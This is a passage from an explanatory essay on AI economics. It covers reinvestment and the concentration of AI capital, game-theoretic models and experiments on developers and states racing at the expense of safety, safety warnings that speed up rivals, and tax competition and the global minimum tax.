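Albrecht's other main objection is to the remedy. Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital, levied globally because owners could otherwise move new investment to low-tax countries. Albrecht replies that owners can also escape a worldwide tax by saving less. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the state takes half of their capital income, new investment has to earn 10% before tax. Owners then build fewer machines, workers have less equipment to use, and wages fall until the remaining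 owners get their 5% again.

In January 2026 Trammell added a note to the essay suggesting an alternative, a flat consumption tax with the revenue shared equally among everyone. In the simplest model of full automation, this discourages neither saving nor spending. But it would not stop capital from becoming concentrated, so he still favours taxing larger fortunes at higher rates if the aim is to spread power. Mowshowitz thinks Albrecht's concern about wages is misplaced in a scenario where human labour no longer matters, because even a small tax could then support everyone. Albrecht's concern is stronger for the decades before that, when most people would still depend on wages and could lose from a tax meant to help them.

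Mowshowitz's main objection is that the essay takes human ownership for granted. He agrees that its conclusion follows if courts protect property of unlimited size and people remain the main owners, but he expects neither condition to last if AI outperforms people at everything. If the law let AI systems own property, they would probably accumulate it faster than people do. If the law barred them from owning property, they might have little reason to respect people's claims to it.

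Trammell and Patel say their essay explores what follows from its premises, which only partly answers this. They argue that ordinary people might keep some political power after losing their economic role, because many could still cause serious damage. Mowshowitz sides with critics who expect that leverage to disappear too. The dispute matters a great deal for predictions about who will own galaxies, but less over the 20 years of the example, because owners' wealth can diverge under ordinary property law well before AI can do all work.

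### Growing apart without racing

Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, this kind of selection does not require anyone to calculate what is most profitable. If the first owner reinvests out of habit and the second enjoys giving money away, both may be content. The first owner, who doesn't hold back, still ends up with 85% of the capital, even though neither has changed its behaviour.

Reinvestment becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if owners care about their share and also want to use their profits for something else. Suppose each of two owners values each percentage point of their joint capital that it holds after 20 years at 1, and values being able to spend or give away half its profits at 20. If one reinvests everything while the other holds back half, the first gets 85 and the second gets 35. If both hold back, each gets 70, and if neither does, each gets 50. Both therefore reinvest everything,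 although both would prefer mutual restraint. If they valued the use of that half at more than 35, each would hold back whatever the other did, and they would not need an agreement.

The release of new models may work differently again. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a developer whose rivals keep pace does best by either jumping ahead or falling back, so its choice depends directly on theirs.

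Even if every member of an agreement complies, outsiders can outgrow the members by reinvesting more of their profits, and penalties for members who cheat would not prevent this. Suppose members own 90% of AI capital and reinvest half their profits, while outsiders own 10% and reinvest everything. If both earn a 20% return each year, the outsiders will own 39% of AI capital after 20 years and more than half after 26.

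Trammell and Patel suggest a legal minimum on spending, similar to the rule that US foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If the law made both owners in the example spend half their profits, their shares would stay equal. They acknowledge that the rule amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a threshold, and that some owners would claim that investments such as research were spending. Mowshowitz expects the rule to cause enormous waste.

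### How investors press managers

The managers of a company may feel they have to reinvest even if they would rather not, because the money belongs to other people. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simple condition for AI investment to pay off:

annual AI revenue ≥ capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + *r* × invested capital.

Here *r* is the cost of capital, the yearly return that investors and lenders require. For example, hypothetical data centres that cost $100 billion, last five years and cost $15 billion a year to run would need annual revenue of $45 billion if *r* is 10%, and $50 billion if investors lose confidence and demand 15%. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) warns that companies that fail to keep getting more from each dollar invested will pay more for capital or struggle to raise it.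 A company that left profitable data centres idle out of restraint could therefore find its next investment harder to finance. The same pressure can also slow a race, because investors who expect poor returns have reason to demand less spending.

Shareholders can also undo a company's restraint without confronting its managers, by investing their dividends in a competitor. Suppose the second owner in the example is a company that pays half its profits to shareholders, who use the money to buy new shares in the first. Total AI capital then grows by 20% a year, as if neither company held back. After 20 years the second company has 9% of the total instead of 15%. Paying dividends slows the build-out only if shareholders use the money for something other than AI capital.

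Spending in 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this account but does not prove that shareholders caused it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) dates an AI infrastructure race among Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to 2023, and reports that Amazon projected its capital spending would rise by more than 50% in 2025. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, since a company that stops investing may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. This pressure comes from competitors, although shareholders would also suffer if the customers left. Apple has made no comparable increase, so a stock market listing alone does not force a company to join the race.

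Borrowing could add to the pressure. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* describes the largest cloud companies as taking on unprecedented debt or redirecting their free cash flow to pay for the build-out. A company that has borrowed to grow owes interest whether or not it holds back, which makes restraint harder.

Some owners reinvest without being pressured to. Patel pointed out in the interview that Mark Zuckerberg, as Meta's controlling shareholder, could have the company pay out its profits as dividends and spend his share. He has preferred to let his wealth compound while Meta builds more data centres.

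## The race for the most capable model

Much of the money that owners reinvest goes into computers for training the next models. Each developer wants to be first with the most capable model, and safety work takes time that a rival may not spend. If the prize for being first is large enough, a developer can gain by cutting precautions, even though this makes a disaster more likely. Game theorists disagree about how often the prize is large enough, because the developer could suffer from the disaster too.

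### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) contains the first formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

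A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *xse*/μ. However, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *x* to the risk of disaster, a loss of *x*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

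*s* = μ/(*en*).

Where the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75. Its expected payoff is 0.375, because it wins half the time and succeeds in three-quarters of those cases. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5, but either could then gain by reducing its precautions slightly. The teams therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, as the owners do.

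Putting other values into the formulas, with μ still at 1.5, gives the following risks of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by cutting precautions. Enmity between teams also raises the risk because it makes losing worse for each of them.

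Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about rivals can lead teams to take fewer precautions. Suppose every team knows that the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. This is worth doing unless the leader has cut its own safety to Δ/*e*, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't react to the gap. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, since they can't win otherwise.

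There are exceptions. When enmity is low, sharing everything can be safer than private knowledge (bottom row of the table). When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can also reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. A high μ lowers the risk in every case, because skipping precautions then makes up for less of a gap in skill.

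An enmity of 1 means that a competitor considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. It would be strange for two companies competing for customers to think this, and a state that fears extinction would not think it either. The model has no separate measure of how bad a disaster would be.

### When a state would pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds such a measure. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. The best choice depends on four variables.

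- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is what a state loses when its rival wins safely. It runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how far a disaster falls below total defeat. A safe win is worth 1 and total defeat 0, so *C* = 2 means that a disaster is worth −2.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the formulas, it makes the outcome depend more on luck and less on speed.

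A state that pauses takes full precautions (*s* = 1), while one that races accepts a 15% risk of disaster (*s* = 0.85) to move faster. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys, including one in which at least 38% of researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more.

Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let *B* be the boost from racing, which equals 1 − *s* divided by the uncertainty. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

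*C* > *WL*(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If its rival races, it does better to pause only when

*C* > *sWL*(exp(*B*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and the uncertainty is 0.1. A state then matches a rival's pause once *C* exceeds 1.6, but pauses alone only once *C* exceeds 8.9. The same model gives the payoffs at three values of *C*, where T is the payoff for racing while the other state pauses, R for a mutual pause, P for a mutual race and S for pausing alone.

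| Cost of losing control | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Assurance game |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is dominant |

The same race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or neither, depending on how bad the two states think a disaster would be. Within the assurance range, the worse they think it would be, the less they need to trust each other in order to pause. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 79% likely to pause, but at *C* = 4 that threshold falls to 31%.

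A smaller prize also helps. If *W* falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* is below about 0.39, a state does better to pause than to race against a state that has paused, even if a disaster is no worse than total defeat. Doubling the uncertainty while leaving *W* at 1 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning. A lower risk of disaster has the opposite effect. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, a state would match a pause only once *C* exceeded 2.9.

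A frontrunner with a clear lead may pause, but the laggard may still race. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's position, so a frontrunner that is ahead by 0.2 stays ahead even if it pauses and the laggard races. At *C* = 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races in the hope of an upset, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". At *C* = 4, the laggard also prefers to pause once the frontrunner has paused, and neither has to trust the other.

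These results make a pause look more attractive than an actual moratorium might be. In the model, a mutual pause removes all risk and one of the states still wins safely later, which is why R stays at 0.50 in every row. A moratorium that delayed superintelligence indefinitely would give neither state that prize, and one that left some danger in place would also be worth less. The model also includes only two states, each choosing once, and Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states.

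They argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. But people give up nothing by signing a letter or telling a pollster they are worried, and governments give up little by signing a declaration. They concede that the scope for a moratorium currently appears limited. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a prohibition.

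### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. This result is a useful warning about how a race could turn hostile. Because the analysis assumes a prisoner's dilemma from the start, it is not evidence that the race is one.

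*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls the race a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. The paper argues that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because racing would increase the risk that great powers go to war, that humans lose control of the AI and that liberal democracy is undermined. For example, a state that expects permanent defeat might attack before its rival builds superintelligence.

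The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" where Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear a rival's victory more. It argues that a normal firm would not build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might if the prize were the world.

That example fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. If the model of Roussel and colleagues is given a 50% risk of disaster, a winner who takes everything and *C* = 1, racing against a state that has paused is worth 0, while a mutual pause is worth 0.50. Each state still races if it expects the other to, because pausing alone is worth −0.49 and a mutual race is worth −0.25. But it would prefer to pause if it thought its rival had more than roughly a one-third chance of pausing. The fear of being second is real, but reliable information about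 the rival could remove it.

The dispute turns on the size of the prize, how long it lasts and how badly a disaster would harm the winner.

How long a lead lasts depends partly on technology. *To regulate or not* (2019), which presents an earlier model of the race, finds that developers who ignore safety are bound to win if supremacy is achievable soon. It also warns that what is best for each developer conflicts with what is best for society only under specific conditions, and that regulation could have unintended effects outside them.

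Being second also has advantages. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), firms that expect a first-mover advantage release products too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments, and then too few firms enter. Such a firm benefits from waiting even when nobody else holds back. The advantage of waiting applies more to releasing a product than to a contest for permanent military supremacy, where there might be no second chance.

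The risk of disaster gives a firm less reason to stay out of the race if a rival's win could cause the same disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose, on average, from achieving artificial general intelligence. Suppose the first firm to achieve it has a 60% chance of winning a prize of 10 and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 20. Winning is worth −2 on average, but letting a rival win is worth −8. A firm therefore races unless its own restraint makes a rival slow down or stop. For the same reason, *C* in the earlier example had to reach 8.9 before a state would pause alone, but only 1.6 before it would match a pause.

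Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for selfish developers, however much they talk of racing. The fact that developers race is weak evidence about which game they are in, because they would race in a prisoner's dilemma and also in an assurance game if they distrusted each other. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders for readers to enter their own probability of doom and other estimates.

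Companies and states may also be in different games. A company can lose only what it owns, so a disaster that killed many outsiders might cost its shareholders little more than an ordinary bankruptcy would. That pushes a company towards a prisoner's dilemma. But a developer that comes second can usually still sell its models, so its *W* is probably below 1. A government that expects its own population to suffer has more reason to consider all the harm, provided it believes the warnings.

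### Races run as experiments

These models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people actually behave. Participants recruited online played in pairs as competing technology companies, and the analysis covers 341 of them.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more per round whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and the two split it if they tied.

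Choosing Unsafe was risky because a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no setback.

The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. A group that the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

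Exploratory analysis found that people responded to each other's choices. In one of the simpler regressions, a player had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had played Safe, but this association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The estimate changes sign for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations isolates the effect of one round on the next.

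The payoffs limit what can be inferred from the players' choices. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 each, slightly more than the 59 they would get from always choosing Safe, so Unsafe was a sensible choice for the pair. At a maximum risk of 60%, they would expect only 27 each from always choosing Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice against an opponent who always played Safe would raise a player's expected payoff from 59 to about 103, so players had a strong incentive to cheat a little.

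A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would gamble with a disaster that hits everyone, which is the externality at issue in a real race. It does somewhat support the idea that unsafe choices spread from one competitor to the next. If they do, early evidence that a rival is holding back could matter a great deal.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same two-player game. They collected 60 records of play for each model and measured how often it chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

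| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but played differently. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of people's next move, but a weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to the best strategy for a pair of identical players.

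Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players. Risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of players, although Armstrong's model suggests it would. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these races don't isolate the effect of the number of competitors.

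The models may not have understood the game well. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood the game better, but their play was easy to change through prompting. Among the models tested with a full range of instructions about appetite for risk, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are better evidence of how a model responds to a particular prompt than of how developers behave, and they give no reason to treat a model as a stand-in for a company's board.

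### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

The players in these experiments could see each other's progress, but real developers often have to infer it, and a safety warning can help them do so. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. This alerted defenders to flaws they had to fix, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model able to find them.

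*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies this side effect with a mathematical model. In it, a developer privately finds evidence that its AI model has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish the evidence as a warning. A warning lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a rival can also use the warning to guess how advanced the developer is.

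Proof of the danger gives the rival more reason not to rush ahead, because it would suffer from an accident too, but a sign that the other developer is ahead gives it more reason to catch up. In Ding's example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced developers, and the rival gains by accelerating if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the other developer is advanced.

Advanced developers have more to lose if a rival speeds up to catch them, so they withhold warnings more often than less advanced developers. If the rival accelerated after every warning, so many advanced developers would stay silent that most warnings would come from developers not worth chasing. The rival therefore accelerates only some of the time, unless the rewards for publishing warnings are large enough that advanced developers would publish them anyway.

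Rewarding developers for publishing warnings can backfire for this reason. The table gives Ding's results for different outside rewards, which could be subsidies or good publicity. The inputs are invented, so the direction of the results matters more than their size.

| Outside reward for reporting | Rival accelerates after a public warning | Change in the probability of an accident, in percentage points |
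|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

In the model, voluntary warnings given without an outside reward always reduce the risk of an accident. Reporting and being chased both harm the developer, so it gives a warning only if doing so makes an accident sufficiently less likely. A moderate reward leads developers to give some warnings they would otherwise withhold. In this example the best reward is about 1.7, and above that the harm from extra acceleration begins to outweigh the benefit of more warnings.

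A confidential channel that reaches defenders but not rivals works much better than public warnings alone. Some advanced developers use it instead of going public, and the rival has less reason to chase those who still publish. Ding assumes that the channel has a narrower reach than a public warning, but still finds that the total reduction in risk is more than six times as large. This assumes that the channel doesn't leak.

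The effect also depends on the rival having a chance to catch up, because news of an insurmountable lead would discourage it from investing. There is little evidence from real cases so far. Ding acknowledges that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI did report starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but it was responding to news of progress rather than to a safety warning.

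Ding groups this work with *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (2026), by Biais, Landier and Vives, and other models in which what rivals can observe affects how much risk they take. News that a rival is holding back can encourage restraint in an assurance game, but news of how capable the rival is can make a developer speed up, as in the models of Armstrong and Ding. Members of an agreement would therefore want proof of each other's restraint without details of each other's progress. The two are hard to separate, because even rivals who learn only that a developer has halted a large training run can infer that it had one under way.

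## Countries competing for AI capital

Governments compete for the chips, data centres and profits that AI investment brings. A country that taxes AI capital more heavily than others loses some of it to them. Each government considers that loss when it sets its rate but ignores the other countries' gain, so all of them tend to tax too little, a problem economists call tax competition. States have moved closer to an agreement in this race than in the others, and dozens of them now apply a global minimum tax to large multinational companies.

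### Why every country sets its rate too low

Suppose two identical countries share 100 units of capital, and each unit earns a profit of 1 a year. At equal tax rates, each country has 50 units. For each percentage point of difference between their rates, 2 units move to the country with the lower rate. At rates of 40% and 30%, the higher-tax country has 30 units and collects 12 a year in revenue, while the lower-tax country has 70 units and collects 21.

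| | B charges 40% | B charges 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 40% | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets 12, B gets 21 |
| A charges 30% | A gets 21, B gets 12 | A gets 15, B gets 15 |

Suppose two countries each have 50 units of AI capital and tax it at 40%, so each collects 20. If one country cuts its rate to 30% and draws 20 units from the other, it collects 21 and the other collects 12. Each country collects more by cutting its rate, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both cut and collect 15 instead of 20.

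The undercutting continues until both countries charge 25% and collect 12.5 each. If one country then raised its rate back to 26%, it would collect 0.48 more on the 48 units that stayed and lose 0.50 on the 2 that left. The other country would gain 0.50 from those 2 units, but the first has no reason to count that. If 4 units moved for each percentage point of difference instead of 2, both rates would fall to 12.5%.

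Small countries gain most from undercutting other countries' tax rates because they have little revenue to lose. A country with one unit of capital and a 40% tax rate collects 0.4. If it cuts the rate to 10% and attracts five more units, it collects 0.6.

Two simplifications in the model make the case for higher taxes look stronger than it is. First, the total amount of capital is fixed, so a high tax in both countries does not reduce it, whereas Albrecht objected that a worldwide tax would lead owners to save less. Second, governments are assumed to care only about revenue, but a government might choose a low rate for other reasons, such as making AI services cheaper for its own people.

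### What fast growth adds

Owners can move capital to a low-tax country by sending new investment there, and Trammell and Patel expect full automation to speed this up. In their example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor then sends all new investment to the other, the lower-tax country will have twice as much of the capital after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, but within one year if it is 100%. Rapid obsolescence also speeds up the shift. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, a country whose investors stop replacing it loses half its stock in about two years.

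Today, factories and offices also have to be near skilled workers. Robots would remove much of that constraint, and new technology might let capital operate in international waters or in space, where no country could tax it.

Fast growth also changes how large a tax haven can become. Suppose a haven with no tax starts with 1% of the world's capital, all other countries tax returns at 40%, and owners reinvest all their after-tax income where they earned it.

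| Return on capital | Growth in taxed countries | Growth in the haven | Years until the haven has more capital than the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 239 |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 47 |
| 100% | 60% | 100% | 21 |

This example assumes that no capital moves to the haven. If owners elsewhere also sent a tenth of their after-tax income there each year, then at a return of 30% the haven would overtake the rest in about 19 years instead of 47.

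Today's tax havens stay small because a country's output depends on its population and technology. Larger countries can therefore pressure a haven without losing much themselves. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that grew through capital alone could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and could then threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. If they are right, a tax agreement would be easiest to enforce while the havens are still small.

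The example assumes that the haven doesn't run short of land or electricity, and that it can turn the capital inside its borders into power even if foreigners own most of it. It also assumes that the other governments spend all their tax revenue. If they invested half of it in AI capital, capital in their countries would grow by 24% a year and the haven would need about 97 years. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that public investment funds also let citizens share in AI profits without discouraging private investors.

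### What a country can tax on its own

The economist Gabriel Zucman argues in *Globalisation, taxation and inequality* (2023) that capital is only as mobile as governments allow it to be and that tax competition is a policy choice. In one of his examples, a country could restrain this competition without other countries' consent by continuing to tax its richest residents for 10 or 15 years after they leave, with a credit for what they pay in their new home. He also points to the automatic exchange of bank information, under which Swiss banks are supposed to report their German clients to Germany every year. That agreement covers financial assets but not property, and of 227 Norwegian taxpayers who owned real estate in Dubai, only 66 had declared it.

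Some income cannot move abroad because it depends on a particular place. Economists use the word "rent" for income above what was needed to induce an investment, and "normal return" for the rest. Suppose a site with a good grid connection saves a data centre $50 million a year compared with the next best site. The host country can tax away nearly all of that saving before the company has a reason to leave. Korinek and Lockwood list unimproved land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and rare earth deposits among the possible sources of rent. They also list unique datasets, but a company can copy those to another country.

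Taxes on place-bound rents cannot raise more than the rents themselves, because nobody would want to own land that was taxed more than it earned. Trammell and Patel attribute about 5% of income to natural resources, so taxes on those resources could not raise more than that. The profits of a dominant AI developer could be a much larger source of rent, but they are not tied to a place in the same way.

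Data centres' need for electricity partly ties them to particular places. Trammell and Patel attribute American companies' data centres in the Gulf states to oil rather than to local workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how some US states have become less eager to attract data centres. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the country's first tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and Ohio and Utah moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them.

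Ohio also requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted electrical capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule protects households from paying for unneeded power lines, but it also makes leaving more expensive for companies, which reduces the mobility that drives tax competition. Faivre and Cen warn that companies could respond to taxes on electricity or water by looking for cheaper jurisdictions, including abroad. The state measures show that some hosts believe they can ask for more, but not how much more companies would pay before building elsewhere.

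A tax on consumption avoids the problem because it depends on where customers live. If a German household buys an AI service, Germany can tax the sale whether the data centre is in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages shrink, as long as people remain the main consumers. In their model, a permanent consumption tax at rate τ (tau) is equivalent to taxing wages and existing wealth at

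τ/(1 + τ).

A 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and on the capital people already own. Like the flat consumption tax Trammell suggested, it doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

The same reasoning supports taxes on AI-generated text, robot services and digital services, as long as they apply only to final customers. Otherwise the tax accumulates along the supply chain. Suppose a developer sells an AI service for 100 to a software company, which adds 50 of value and sells it to a bank, which adds another 50 and sells it to a customer. A 10% tax on the last sale alone would make the final price 220. A 10% tax on all three sales would make it 248.60, an effective rate of 24.3%. The three companies could avoid most of the tax by merging, even if the merger made nothing cheaper to produce. Korinek and Lockwood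 would prevent this with a value-added tax, which businesses can reclaim on what they buy.

That accumulation is one of several reasons Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, opposes taxes on chips, data centres and other AI inputs. Another is Albrecht's argument that taxing capital lowers wages, but that argument depends on machines continuing to complement labour. Michel notes that American workers' share of net income is still close to its long-run average of 69%. This is good evidence about the present but little help in predicting what would happen under full automation.

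Michel also argues that an AI tax could not raise enough money. Even a 100% tax on a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending next year would not cover the US budget deficit, and companies would move development abroad in response. This is a strong objection to relying on such a tax for revenue, but it matters less for an automation tax, which is meant to change how firms behave.

An owner who reinvests everything pays almost no consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AI systems use most of what they produce, leaving little for human consumers. Governments would then have to tax AI capital itself. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%. But the model includes only one government. With several, each could attract capital by taxing it less, so they would need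 an agreement after all.

### A minimum rate that outsiders cannot undercut

Michel thinks a new tax is unnecessary because existing taxes on profits already capture unusually high returns. But those taxes work only if companies report their profits where the taxes apply. A company can register the rights to an AI model in a tax haven and have its subsidiaries elsewhere pay to use the model. This moves profits to the haven without moving any machines. Research cited in Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests that multinationals shift around 40% of their profits offshore. The same essay puts the cost to governments at $100–240 billion a year.

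In 2021, about 140 countries and territories agreed in principle to a minimum tax of 15% on multinationals' profits. Earlier international agreements had dealt with how to measure profits and divide them between countries. According to Zucman, the 2021 agreement was the first to limit how low a tax rate could go. The minimum tax covers multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million and began to apply in 2024.

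Suppose a group with a German parent company reports €100 million of profit in a tax haven where it has no staff or equipment. The haven taxes this profit at 5%, so the group pays €5 million, which is €10 million short of the 15% minimum. The rules give three sets of countries the right to collect this €10 million top-up, in a fixed order.

| Order | Who may collect the €10 million | Name of the rule |
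|---|---|---|
| 1 | The haven, where the group earned the profit | Domestic minimum top-up tax |
| 2 | Germany, if the haven does not collect | Income inclusion rule |
| 3 | Other countries where the group operates, if Germany does not collect either | Undertaxed profits rule |

The group pays €15 million in each case, so it gains nothing from the haven's low rate. If the haven refuses to collect the top-up, Germany collects the €10 million instead, and the group's tax bill stays the same. The haven therefore does best to collect the money itself, even if it opposed the agreement. If enough other countries applied the rules, a country in the two-country example could no longer attract capital by undercutting the minimum.

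Countries can still compete on tax rates above 15%. The haven in the growth example would overtake the rest of the world after about 75 years, instead of 47, if it charged 15% and other countries charged 40%.

### What the tax has done so far

Known havens have behaved much as the rules intend. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the minimum tax, officially called Pillar Two. Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. Ireland's deputy prime minister expects the top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

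A good test of the agreement is whether multinationals pay more tax in total without cutting investment. A haven's windfall is weaker evidence, since a haven could collect more money while multinationals shifted as much profit as before. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the group of mostly rich countries that hosts the tax talks, examined multinationals' tax payments and investment in *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*. The study compared multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began.

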